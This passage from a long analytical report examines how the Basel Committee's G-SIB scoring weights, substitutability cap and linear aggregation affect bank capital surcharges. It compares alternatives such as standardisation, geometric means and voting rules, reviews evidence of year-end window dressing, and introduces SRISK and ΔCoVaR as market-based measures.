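With the cap in place, the categories' effective weights, measured by share of variation, run from 17 to 26 percent, a much narrower range than in the simulation. Because the categories are correlated, each one's share depends on its overlap with the others as well as on its own spread. The criticism is therefore right about the direction of the effect, which is moderate for the sample as a whole but large for a few specialised banks.

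### The cap on substitutability

After analysing three years of bank data, the Basel Committee reported in 2013 that the substitutability category affected the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than the Committee had intended. It responded by capping the category score at 500 points, which is 5 percent of the sample's total. Because the category has a 20 percent weight, it can add at most 100 points to a bank's final score.

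Benoit and colleagues rebuilt the November 2015 list, matching the official one exactly, and then removed the cap. It affected four banks:

| Bank | Final score without cap | Final score with cap | Bucket without cap | Bucket with cap | Share of points from substitutability, without and with cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JP Morgan Chase | 629 | 495 | 5 | 4 | 37%, 20% |
| Citigroup | 495 | 427 | 4 | 3 | 34%, 23% |
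| Bank of New York Mellon | 225 | 151 | 1 | 1 | 77%, 66% |
| State Street | 168 | 148 | 1 | 1 | 71%, 68% |

The two custody specialists lost points but stayed in the same bucket, so the cap did not change their surcharge. JP Morgan Chase saved one percentage point on €1,213 billion of risk-weighted assets, or €12.13 billion of capital. Citigroup saved half a point on €998 billion, or €4.99 billion. Together they saved €17.12 billion, or 6.6 percent of all the extra capital the surcharges required. On the previous year's data the cap also lowered Deutsche Bank's surcharge, and the three banks together saved €25.63 billion. JP Morgan Chase accounted for €20.13 billion of that, nearly 17 percent of its core capital.

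The Committee could have set the cap elsewhere, and the choice has large consequences. When the researchers capped the 20 highest values in all five categories, there were 30 bucket changes. Across the caps they tried, required capital fell by as much as €137 billion, more than half of the total surcharge. Nobody has proposed capping 20 banks in every category, and doing so would erase most of the differences among the banks the score is meant to rank. The €137 billion is therefore best read as an outer limit, while the rule that regulators actually used had an effect of €17 billion.

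A cap also changes banks' incentives. JP Morgan Chase's uncapped substitutability score was 1,168, so it could have cut its payments, custody and underwriting business by more than half, or doubled it, without changing its final score. Benoit and colleagues add that if caps are available, banks that score very high in one category will lobby for a cap on it.

They similarly complain that the uncapped score gives banks a stronger incentive to cut back in the more uneven categories. This complaint seems weaker. If custody and total exposures have the same nominal weight, a bank that gives up 1 percent of the sample's custody business lowers its uncapped score by as much as if it gave up 1 percent of the sample's total exposures, however unevenly either is spread across banks. A dominant bank does lower its score more than a smaller bank would by shrinking a business by a tenth, but only because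 it starts with a larger share.

The substitutability cap still applies. *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk Quantum, found that the cap had again kept both banks' requirements down. It was the tenth year in a row for JP Morgan, and the analysis linked this to a stalled review of the framework. The consultation the Basel Committee opened in October 2026 does not change the cap. The first of the two scores in the US Federal Reserve's rule has the same cap, written as 100 points after weighting.

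### Dividing by the standard deviation instead

Benoit and colleagues recommend standardising all five categories and dropping the cap. Since the category means are equal, subtracting them would not change the ranking. Dividing each category score by its standard deviation before averaging is enough.

With the end-2014 figures, this has the same effect as keeping the Basel shares and changing the nominal weights to about 25 percent for size, 26 for interconnectedness, 14 for substitutability, 17 for complexity and 19 for cross-jurisdictional activity. Large lenders with little custody or derivatives business therefore rise, and banks with a lot of trading or foreign business fall.

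The standardised scores identified the same 30 banks as the official list. Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China each moved up a bucket, which would have raised their capital requirements by €5.2 billion and €8.4 billion. HSBC and Morgan Stanley each moved down one, which would have lowered theirs by €5.0 billion and €1.9 billion. The four banks affected by the cap stayed in the same buckets, so standardisation gave them the same surcharges as the Committee's cruder method. The two methods differed more on the previous year's data. Standardisation added China Construction Bank to the list and removed Standard Chartered and State Street, leaving only 26 banks on both lists.

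The researchers' claim that standardisation, unlike a cap, needs no arbitrary choices is true of the scores but not of the capital requirements. Standardised scores are on a different scale, so the Basel cut-offs no longer apply and the researchers had to choose new ones. They chose 102, 183, 223 and 400, where they saw large gaps between neighbouring banks. With other cut-offs, different banks would have changed bucket.

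Standardisation does not quite equalise the categories' shares of the variation either, because a category strongly correlated with the others still has a share larger than its weight. With the correlations in the 2016 paper, which include the cap, the shares after standardisation would range from about 18 percent for substitutability to 22 percent for interconnectedness.

*Smart systemic-risk scores* (Benoit, 2024) addresses this with a technique from portfolio management. An investor who holds equal amounts of shares and government bonds gets most of the portfolio's ups and downs from the shares, and can balance them by holding fewer shares and more bonds until both contribute equally to the portfolio's risk. Benoit treats the categories as the assets and the spread of final scores across banks as the risk, and chooses weights so that every category contributes equally to that spread. The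 method accounts for correlations as well as standard deviations, and Benoit offers it as an alternative to the cap. With only two categories, it gives the same weights as standardisation, which are 90 and 10 in the five-bank example. With five categories as strongly correlated as those used for banks, accounting for correlations probably changes the weights only slightly.

### Stated weights in other indices

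The gap between a written weight and its effect is also common outside banking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?*, examined six composite scores, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. They measured an indicator's importance as the fraction of the variation in the final score that could be predicted from that indicator alone. This was often very different from the importance that compilers had declared. Changing the weights could not always fix the mismatch, because correlations among indicators often meant that no set of positive weights would produce the declared importance.

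Becker and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, used an optimisation procedure to choose weights. The builder first decides how important each indicator should be, and the procedure then searches for the weights that come closest to producing that importance. They tried it on three indices, including the Good Country Index.

If the prediction is a straight line, this measure is the squared correlation between the category score and the final score. For the end-2014 data with the cap, it is 92 percent for interconnectedness, 83 for complexity, 77 for size, 70 for cross-jurisdictional activity and 63 for substitutability. These add up to far more than 100 percent because the category scores are correlated. Interconnectedness has the smallest spread of the five and one of the smallest shares of the variation, but it is the best single predictor of a bank's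 final score, because banks that score high in any other category tend to score high on interconnectedness too.

A regulator who wants to equalise influence therefore has to specify whether that means how well each category predicts the total score or how much of the total's variation it contributes. Interconnectedness predicts the total very well, but cutting its weight for that reason would further reduce its share of the variation, which is already below 20 percent.

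### When concentration is part of the harm

All these remedies correct for a category's uneven distribution, but for substitutability, that unevenness may be what the score should capture. Customers struggle to replace a service when few other firms provide it, and a market in which one bank has 17 percent of all custody assets is more exposed to that bank's failure than one in which the largest has 3 percent. Benoit and colleagues find it surprising that the cap reduces the importance of payments, custody and underwriting, given how much concern these functions caused when Lehman Brothers failed.

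Standardisation has a similar weakness. The standard deviation rises as a market becomes more concentrated, so each point of market share adds less to the score.

Suppose that, among the five invented banks, bank E takes over more custody business and the custody shares change from 5, 5, 10, 10 and 70 to 2, 2, 3, 3 and 90. E's raw average rises from 43 to 53, but its standardised score barely moves, from 0.289 to 0.293, because the standard deviation grows almost as fast as E's distance from the mean. Bank A loses more than half of its custody business, yet its standardised score rises from 0.41 to 0.45 and it extends its lead. In a sample of five, no bank can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, and E had almost reached that limit before the change. A sample of 75 or more banks allows much higher values, so the effect on the real list would be milder but in the same direction.

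Standardised weights would also change every year with the spread of the data. Under the present formula, a bank's score depends on other banks only through the sample totals. After standardisation, it would also depend on how unequal the banks are, so a merger between two custody banks could change the score of a bank that does no custody business.

Assets under custody belong to the clients, and a custodian's failure mainly interrupts access to them, so the failure of a bank with 17 percent of custody may do less harm than the failure of a bank with 17 percent of the sample's total exposures. This supports giving custody a lower weight for every bank, but it does not support a cap, under which a bank with 17 percent of the market counts as no more important than one with 5 percent, or a weight that falls automatically as the market becomes more concentrated.

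Whether the Basel score is biased depends on what the 20 percent weight means. If it means that 1 percent of the world's activity does as much harm in one category as in another, the raw shares are the right input and the differences in their spread are meaningful. If it means that each category should influence the ranking equally, the score fails to achieve this, and standardisation or Benoit's weights come closer. The Committee's 2013 remark about an unintended impact fits the second meaning better, though the Committee corrected only one category and left complexity alone. The first meaning makes more sense for a score that is supposed to measure the impact of failure, but there is little evidence for equal harm, as discussed in the previous section.

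### The American weight that came out at 30 percent

The second US score includes short-term wholesale funding. When the Federal Reserve adopted the rule in 2015, it intended this category to supply 20 percent of the points, like each of the other four. The category instead supplied 30.7 percent of the US G-SIBs' points at end-2016 and still supplied 28.9 percent at end-2024.

The Fed had no worldwide total for short-term funding to divide by, so it chose the multiplier of 350 using estimates of the eight American G-SIBs' short-term funding. Banks were only beginning to report these figures, and the quality of the data varied. The Fed now cites this as one reason the multiplier missed its target.

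The second score also does not divide by the sample's current totals each year, as the Basel method does to keep its categories level. For the four categories other than short-term funding, it uses fixed coefficients based on global totals for 2012 and 2013, so a bank's score depends only on its own figures. As banks grow with the economy, these four categories supply more and more points. Short-term funding is measured as a ratio to risk-weighted assets, so it does not grow merely because a bank does. Its share of the score should therefore have fallen over time. It did fall a little, but it started so high that it was still well above 20 percent eight years later.

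The fixed coefficients also raised the scores. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' second scores rose by 18 percent in total, while their first scores fell by 3 percent.

The Federal Reserve's March 2026 proposal would correct both problems. It would set the new multiplier for short-term funding at 23.003, based on end-2024 data, divide the other coefficients by 1.2, and from then on adjust all of them for US economic growth.

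Correcting the weight can change how much capital the banks must hold. If the other four categories kept their points and short-term funding fell from 28.9 to 20 percent of the total, the eight banks' combined second score would drop by about 11 percent. The Fed could also have reached 20 percent by raising the other four categories' points, which would not have lowered the combined score. The choice between these methods depends on how much capital the banks should hold, which the goal of a 20 percent weight does not determine.

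The proposal also defines the target as a share of the eight banks' combined points on one date. Individual banks can be far from 20 percent, and the common growth adjustment will not keep the categories in balance if short-term funding grows faster or slower than the rest. A 20 percent share of the points would not give short-term funding 20 percent of the influence on the ranking. If all eight banks had identical funding scores, the category could supply a fifth of their points without affecting their order.

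The Fed has not yet adopted the proposal, so the multiplier of 350 remains in force. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, gave no date for adopting it when she testified on 1 December, EconoTimes reported.

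## What does adding the categories together assume?

Even if the Basel Committee had ideal weights, it would still have to decide how to combine the five category scores. It averages them, which is a form of linear aggregation (a weighted sum or average). This choice involves assumptions about how much of one activity makes up for another, how fast harm grows as a bank grows, and whether one kind of harm can make another worse.

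### A weight is a rate of exchange

When categories are added together, their weights set how much of one makes up for a given loss in another while the total stays the same. This is narrower than the usual reading of a weight of 20 percent as a statement of importance. The OECD illustrates this with the Technology Achievement Index, whose eight indicators have equal weights. Adding them implies that a country could give up 2 percent of its patents or university enrolment in exchange for 2 percent more electricity consumption and be no worse off.

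In the Basel score, one point of complexity offsets one point of size. The rates in euros are less obvious because they also depend on the number of indicators in each category and on the sample totals. The end-2024 totals give these amounts for the indicators that measure year-end balances:

| Indicator | Change that moves a bank's final score by one point (€ billion) |
| --- | --- |
| Level 3 assets | 1.1 |
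| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.7 |
| Intra-financial system liabilities | 16.7 |
| Intra-financial system assets | 17.0 |
| Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 21.8 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 26.5 |
| Securities outstanding | 30.3 |
| Total exposures | 56.1 |
| Assets under custody | 342 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives (notional amount) | 1,074 |

One euro of Level 3 assets therefore counts as much as 50 euros of total exposures. Nobody on the Committee chose that ratio, and it changes every year with the totals. It may be reasonable, since Level 3 assets are hard to sell quickly, but anyone defending the score has to defend this ratio as well as the 20 percent category weights.

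The OECD uses the term compensability for the extent to which a high value on one dimension offsets a low value on another. A sum is fully compensatory because enough extra business in one category makes up for any shortfall in another, at a rate that stays the same however unevenly the bank's business is spread across the categories.

### Proportional harm and separate channels

A sum also implies that harm grows in proportion to each indicator. A custodian that grows from 1 to 2 percent of the world's custody assets gains as many points as one that grows from 16 to 17 percent. If two banks merge and all their business continues, the merged bank's score is the sum of their scores, apart from the cap on substitutability and any business they did with each other. If regulators split JPMorgan Chase into ten equal banks, the ten scores would add up to the old one, so on a literal reading the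 total potential harm would be the same.

The Committee includes size because a very large bank is hard to replace, which suggests that harm rises faster than size. If such a bank were split into ten, the smaller banks might also fail at different times, so the other nine could take on a failed bank's customers. But if all ten held the same kinds of loans, they could all fail in the same recession. The break-up would then achieve much less, and treating harm as proportional to size would be a fair approximation.

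The OECD sets out a further condition, which economists call preference independence. Adding is valid only if the indicators neither amplify nor dampen each other, so that the rate of exchange between two of them does not depend on the level of the others. In the handbook's counterexample from ecology, laboratory experiments showed that four acidifying pollutants together damaged plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

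Something similar seems likely for banks, because cross-border business and complexity both make a bank harder to wind up. If courts in twenty countries have to untangle a derivatives book, the two difficulties may well multiply. In the Basel score, however, an extra point of complexity adds the same amount whether a bank is purely domestic or has branches in many countries. The Committee could add a term that multiplies the two categories, but it would have even less evidence for that term's weight than it has for the existing weights.

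### One dominant category or five equal ones

Consider two invented banks. The even bank scores 300 in every category. The specialist scores 900 in one category and 150 in each of the other four. Both average 300, so the Basel method puts them in the same bucket. Other rules separate them:

| Rule | Even bank | Specialist | Effect on the specialist's score of one more point in its strong category | Effect of one more point in one weak category |
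| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 300 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 300 | 215 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Arithmetic mean | 300 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic mean | 300 | 424 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Maximum | 300 | 900 | 1 | 0 |

The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product, and the quadratic mean is the square root of the average of their squares. Caperna notes in *Step 6*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean. The quadratic mean is never lower than the arithmetic mean, and all three are equal only when the five scores are the same. With the current cut-offs, the specialist would be in bucket 1 under the geometric mean, bucket 2 under the arithmetic mean and bucket 3 under the quadratic mean. A regulator who switched to a different mean would have to reset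 the cut-offs, but the order of the two banks would still depend on which mean was used.

A conjunctive rule applies only when several thresholds are all met. If the Committee designated banks with at least 200 points in every category, the list would include the even bank but not the specialist. If 500 points in any one category were enough, the result would be reversed.

The OECD recommends the geometric mean for index builders who want to limit how far a high score on one indicator can offset low scores on others. It compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 percent, while a one-point gain on any indicator increases the second country's by only 4 percent. The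 geometric mean therefore encourages governments to work on their weaknesses. It suits an index of performance, because excellent universities do not make up for a lack of hospitals.

In a score for the impact of failure, a high number is bad, so the same property has the wrong effect. The specialist could lower its geometric score most easily by shrinking the four businesses in which it is already small, and it would have little reason to shrink the one it dominates. A bank that handled half the world's payments but had no foreign business would score zero. Near zero, the trade-offs between categories become absurd. A bank with 500 points in each of four categories and one point in cross-jurisdictional activity has a geometric mean of 144. Doubling its foreign business would raise that to 166, but would raise the arithmetic mean by only 0.2 points.

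A firm that dominates one channel can do great harm through that channel alone. If the largest payments bank fails, the payments stop, whether or not the bank also trades derivatives. This favours the quadratic mean or something like it, at least for substitutability, where the harm comes from customers having nowhere else to go. But the quadratic mean depends more heavily on weighting the categories correctly against each other. If a point of custody does less harm than a point of size, squaring the scores exaggerates the error of treating them as equal.

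The cap on substitutability moves the Basel score in the opposite direction. If the specialist's 900 points were in that category, the cap would cut them to 500, and the specialist's final score would be 220, close to its geometric mean. The Committee therefore already departs from a plain average, in the direction that is harder to justify for a measure of harm.

### Voting instead of adding

Some index builders think that no amount of economic growth should make up for environmental damage or a loss of social cohesion. For them, the OECD recommends non-compensatory methods, which come from voting theory. Each indicator ranks the countries, and its weight is the number of votes its ranking gets, so the weight measures the indicator's importance.

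The handbook shows how much the voting rule matters with an example of 21 indicators and four countries, a, b, c and d. Three indicators rank them a, b, c, d; five rank them a, c, b, d; seven rank them b, d, c, a; and six rank them c, b, d, a. Country a has the most first places, with eight, but 13 indicators rank it last. Under the rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, a country gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Country b wins with 44 points, ahead of c with 38, a with 24 and d with 20. Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, compared candidates in pairs. Country c wins under his rule because a majority of indicators ranks it higher in each of its three pairings.

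Borda's rule is still compensatory, since points from one indicator make up for points lost on another, and removing the last-placed country can change which one comes first. Condorcet's rule is non-compensatory, but it can produce a cycle. In an example with 60 indicators, a beats b by 33 to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25. The handbook resolves such cycles by choosing the full ranking with the most support summed over all pairs. Ten countries have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so a list of 75 banks would need an approximate algorithm.

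In the invented example, pairwise voting ranks the even bank above the specialist because the even bank scores higher in four of the five categories. The ranking would be the same if the specialist scored 9,000 in its strong category, because the method uses only the order of the scores. Ignoring the size of the differences is a serious defect in a measure of harm. Voting also doesn't show how far apart the banks are overall, and a capital rule depends on how far a bank is above the cut-off.

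Each method needs data on a particular measurement scale. The OECD takes these conditions from work by Ebert and Welsch (2004):

| Method | Scale it needs | What a weight means | Compensability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | One common unit for all indicators; the zero points may differ | Rate of exchange, the same for everyone | Full |
| Geometric | A true zero and positive values; the units may differ | Percentage rise in the score for a 1 percent rise in the indicator | Partial, weakest at low scores |
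| Pairwise voting | Only an order from low to high | Importance, as a number of votes | None |

Converting one indicator from dollars to euros doesn't change a ranking based on geometric means, because it multiplies every bank's mean by the same factor. In a sum, the same conversion changes that indicator's size relative to the others and can reorder the banks. The Committee avoids this by using shares of the sample totals, which have no currency. Standardised scores cannot go into a geometric mean, because about half of them are negative.

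The choice of method can have large effects on rankings. The OECD ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index with equal weights. South Korea came 5th with the linear method, 9th with pairwise voting and 16th with the geometric mean, mainly because its scores for internet use and royalties were very low. Belgium came 14th with the linear method, 17th with pairwise voting and 9th with the geometric mean. When the OECD kept the linear method but tried four quite different sets of weights, each the same for every country, South Korea's rank varied only between 2nd and 5th.

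### The Human Development Index changes its formula

The best-known case of a score that switched from one mean to another is the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI). It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three parts, and since then it has been their geometric mean:

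**old index = (L + S + Y) ÷ 3**

**new index = (L × S × Y)^(1/3)**

Here L, S and Y are the rescaled values for life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the index, wanted to drop the assumption that the three dimensions were perfect substitutes. Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, objected to a consequence that the publishers had not discussed. An index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on a year of life, which is the extra income needed to keep the index constant if life expectancy falls by a year. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) puts that price at $0.51 per person per year for Zimbabwe and about $9,000 for the richest countries. The second figure is more than 17,000 times the first, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the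 poorest. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a person and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore raise the country's index.

The cause is visible in the algebra. Income enters the index as a logarithm, and the price of a year of life works out as follows:

**old price = income × ln(maximum income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (maximum − minimum life expectancy)**

**new price = income × ln(income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (life expectancy − minimum life expectancy)**

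The maximum and minimum are the fixed bounds that the publishers use for rescaling. Under the old formula, a year of life was worth the same percentage of income everywhere. Under the new one, the percentage shrinks towards zero as a country's income approaches the minimum, and Zimbabwe's income was close to it. A geometric bank score is very sensitive to changes in a tiny foreign business for the same reason. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. Other choices of bounds would have softened the effect. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic returns.

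William Easterly and Laura Freschi, of New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), used Ravallion's work to argue that the change made Africa look worse than it should. In a reply carried by PelicanWeb, the team behind the index said critics should judge a method by the soundness of its principles, not by whether they like the results. A rejoinder, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and changed only the formula. The geometric mean sharply lowered the scores of low-index countries, which were disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

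The team's principle is sound, but it does not answer Ravallion's objection, because he was criticising an implied price, which is part of the method. Ravallion had proposed replacing the HDI with one of a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. A later reply, *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, supports his view that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but finds that the HDI gives more sensible rankings. The paper traces each problem to a mathematical assumption and shows how to build an index that avoids both. An index builder therefore has to check the trade-offs and the rankings separately, since a formula can do well on one and badly on the other.

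Urzúa and Vilbert (2024) confirm in *An Oddity in the Human Development Index* that the index's publishers kept the geometric mean. The Basel Committee could learn from the episode without copying the formula. Anyone who changes how a score combines its parts also changes every trade-off between them, and can calculate the new trade-offs beforehand.

### Bank rules already mix several methods

The Basel capital requirement is nonlinear, even though the score is linear. Suppose two banks each have 200 points and €800 billion of risk-weighted assets. Each has a surcharge of 1 percent, so together they must hold €16 billion of extra capital. If they merge, the new bank has 400 points, falls in bucket 3 and must hold 2 percent of €1,600 billion, which is €32 billion. The merger doubles the extra capital without changing the total score.

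Even if harm were proportional to the score, regulators would have reason for part of this increase, because they want to make failure less likely where it would do more damage. In a rough calculation under that assumption, if every extra percentage point of capital cuts a bank's chance of failure by the same fraction, regulators must add the same amount to the surcharge each time the score doubles to hold expected harm constant. Moving from the middle of one bucket to the middle of the next raises the score by 56 percent at first, then by 36, 26 and 21 percent. If the step of 0.5 percentage points from bucket 1 to bucket 2 is right, the later steps should be about 0.35, 0.26 and 0.21, but the Committee's are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The surcharges therefore rise as if harm grew faster than the score, though the Committee explains the steep top end as a deterrent to growth.

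American rules use a maximum as well as a sum. A bank that reaches 130 points on the Federal Reserve's first score must calculate a second score and hold the larger of the two resulting surcharges, so a low score on one cannot offset a high score on the other. But a bank with only 125 points on the first score does not have to calculate the second, even if it relies heavily on short-term funding.

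The second method is typically stricter and so sets the requirement for US banks, according to *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024). If a bank's second score decides its surcharge, the surcharge does not rise when the bank grows in payments, custody, underwriting or trading volume, because the second score includes none of these. Taking the larger of two imperfect measures also biases the surcharge upward, because an error that inflates either score can raise it, while an error that lowers one of them often has no effect. That bias may be acceptable if regulators fear too little capital more than too much.

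The rule that a bank holds the higher of its global and domestic surcharges also uses a maximum. If the domestic surcharge is higher, lowering the bank's global score does not reduce the surcharge it must hold.

### Banks trim what is cheapest to trim

Adding the categories together gives each indicator a fixed weight, so a bank that wants to lose a few points can work out which business costs it the least to shrink per point. It will shrink that business, which may not be the one that would do the most harm if the bank failed. In the table above, losing one point takes a cut of more than €1 trillion in derivatives, but dealers can cancel large volumes of offsetting contracts without giving up much income. A loan book is much harder to shrink and rebuild within weeks.

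Most indicators are also year-end balances, which makes window dressing possible. Naylor and colleagues, economists at the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the European Central Bank, tested how much of it the surcharge causes. They used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 for 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions, covering about 97 percent of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. They compared the notional amount of each bank's derivatives at year-end with the amounts at the quarter-ends before and after.

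Year-end drops alone are weak evidence of deliberate trimming, because business slows in December and other rules also use year-end figures. The researchers therefore used the buckets, which give a bank just below a threshold much more reason to trim than a bank far from any threshold. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a threshold with the other 55 to see how each group's behaviour changed once the surcharge began in 2016.

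Before 2016 both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end. Afterwards the comparison group's reductions stayed about the same, while those of the group near the thresholds rose above 20 percent in 2019 and were still close to 15 percent in 2020 and 2021. After allowing for size, business model, capital and country, the researchers estimated that the surcharge led to an additional reduction of 8 percentage points. On the group's €351 trillion of derivatives, that is roughly €30 trillion, about 5 percent of the global total and around half of the year-end drop. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a later brief on the same work, gives a range of 3 to 5 percent. For repos, short-term loans backed by securities, the effect went in the same direction but was less robust.

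The average reductions since 2016 follow the strength of the incentive:

| Banks | Number | Average year-end reduction in derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All banks in the study | 70 | 9% |
| Banks with large trading books | 36 | 14% |
| Of these, banks whose global surcharge is at least as high as their domestic one | 17 | 18% |
| Of these, banks usually just below a threshold | 10 | 22% |

The evidence has some weak points. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2020 and 2021. The grouping also depends partly on banks' scores after trimming, so heavy trimmers may have ended up just below a threshold because they trimmed. This cannot explain much, though, because €30 trillion spread over 15 banks is €2 trillion each, which moves a score by less than 2 points, and the group covers a range of 40 points.

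The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Under the paper's printed formula for window dressing, a bank whose derivatives fall from 100 to 90 and return to 100 gets a value of 20 percent, twice the actual drop. If the calculations follow that formula, the reductions are half as large as stated, and the €30 trillion would be closer to €15 trillion.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes the finding for its own members. Its *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examined US data for 2018 to 2023 and found no clear and compelling case of systematic window dressing. The Forum's members would face higher surcharges if their scores rose. Eight banks over six years are also too few to separate the effect of the surcharge from ordinary year-end patterns. The larger international sample is better suited to the question, but it does not show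 how much the American banks contributed to the finding.

Year-end trimming can change which banks are on the list. Naylor and colleagues cite a study of European banks by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2023), which estimated that up to 13 banks faced lower requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end reductions, and that three avoided designation. Trimming also raises the scores of banks that cannot trim. Each score is a share of the sample total, so a retail bank with a stable balance sheet gets a higher score when trading banks shrink in December.

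### From year-end figures to averages

On the same day as the study, the Basel Committee (2024) published its proposal to replace year-end values with averages. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024) reported a proposed start on 1 January 2027, after a transitional year in which banks would report both measures. The Committee also asked whether to limit the reporting burden by applying the requirement to fewer banks. The final amendments followed in October 2026.

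There is some evidence that averaging discourages banks from cutting their positions at quarter-end. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Regulators in several countries already required banks to calculate it using daily averages, while banks in the European Union could use quarter-end figures. Aldasoro and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Naylor and colleagues, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere.

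Yearly averages make a brief reduction almost useless, since a bank that halves a position for one week lowers its average by about 1 percent. But averaging doesn't change the thresholds or how many points each activity adds to the score. The invented bank from the first section, with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, would still need €4 billion less capital if its score fell from 232 points to 229. It could achieve this by cutting the notional amount of its derivatives by about €3.2 trillion, roughly a fifth, for the whole year. If it did so by cancelling contracts that offset each other, the losses its failure would cause might hardly change.

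## Do SRISK and CoVaR pick out the same banks as the Basel score?

Neither SRISK nor ΔCoVaR reproduces the official list of G-SIBs. They are the two best known of several measures of systemic importance that economists developed after the 2008 crisis using share prices instead of the figures banks report to supervisors. A bank has far less control over its share price than over those figures, which it can lower by shrinking its derivatives book for a few weeks. SRISK is the capital a firm is expected to lack if the whole market falls sharply. ΔCoVaR is the rise in the system's tail loss when a given firm moves from its normal state to distress. In the fullest comparison, Busch and colleagues found that a list based on ΔCoVaR and the official one agreed on 58 percent of the banks between 2014 and 2018.

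### SRISK as a capital shortfall

SRISK starts from a scenario in which the stock market falls by 40 percent in six months. It is the difference between the capital a firm would need after such a fall and the capital it would have left. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2024), in *Systemic Risk Measures*, give this formula:

**SRISK = k × [D + (1 − LRMES) × W] − (1 − LRMES) × W**

Here W is the market value of the firm's shares, D is its liabilities, and k is the ratio of equity to assets it must maintain. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of W that the firm loses on average in the scenario.

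Suppose a bank has debt of 900, equity of 100, a required ratio of 8 percent and an LRMES of 40 percent. In a market crash its equity falls to 60, and its assets, measured as debt plus equity, fall to 960. It then needs equity of 76.8 (8 percent of 960), so its SRISK is 16.8. Before the crash it needed 80 and had 100. Any crash that cut its equity by more than about 22 percent would leave it short of capital.

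Each additional 100 of debt adds 8 to SRISK, and a bank twice as large with the same ratios has twice the SRISK. SRISK also depends on the share price. If the shares doubled in value while the business stayed the same, a 40 percent loss would leave 120 of equity and the shortfall of 16.8 would become a surplus of 38.4, but the Basel score would hardly change.

The result also depends on the required ratio. New York University, which publishes SRISK for firms worldwide, normally uses 8 percent but has used 5.5 percent for European banks because they follow different accounting rules. At 5.5 percent, the bank in the example would need only 52.8 after the crash and would have a surplus of 7.2.

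### ΔCoVaR as a change in the market's tail loss

ΔCoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that an investment exceeds only rarely, for instance on one day in 100. CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole system, given the state of one bank. Adrian and Brunnermeier, who proposed the measure, compare CoVaR when the bank is having one of its own worst days with CoVaR when it is having a median day:

**ΔCoVaR = slope × (bank's tail loss − bank's median loss)**

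The slope comes from a quantile regression that estimates, for each size of bank loss, the loss that the market exceeds on only one day in 100. An ordinary regression would estimate the average market loss instead.

Suppose the line starts at 1.5 percent and has a slope of 0.3. On a median day the bank loses nothing, and the market's tail loss is 1.5 percent. On its one-in-100 day the bank loses 6 percent, and the market's tail loss is 1.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.3 percent. ΔCoVaR is therefore 0.3 × (6 − 0) = 1.8 percentage points. The formula has no term for the bank's size, so a small bank whose shares move closely with the market can score higher than a very large one.

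### Two directions

ΔCoVaR measures how the financial system does when a bank is in distress, while SRISK measures a bank's capital shortfall when the system is in distress. The Basel Committee ranks banks by the impact of their failure. Only ΔCoVaR matches this aim, which is why Busch and colleagues chose it over SRISK. One defence of SRISK is that a bank that runs short of capital while every other bank is also struggling will find neither buyers nor new shareholders, so its failure does more harm than it would in calm times. But this treats the size of a bank's shortfall as a proxy for the damage to others.

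The direction can reverse a ranking. Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2011), three of whom later wrote the criticism of the Basel weights discussed above, derived the measures from one common model in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*. If correlation captures the whole link between a bank and the market, the bank's expected loss in a crash is proportional to its beta, which is its correlation with the market times its own volatility, divided by the market's volatility. If returns also follow a normal distribution, ΔCoVaR is proportional to the correlation alone. Two invented banks illustrate this, with a market whose daily volatility is 1 percent:

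| | Bank A | Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily volatility of its shares | 2% | 4% |
| Correlation with the market | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Beta | 1.6 | 2.4 |
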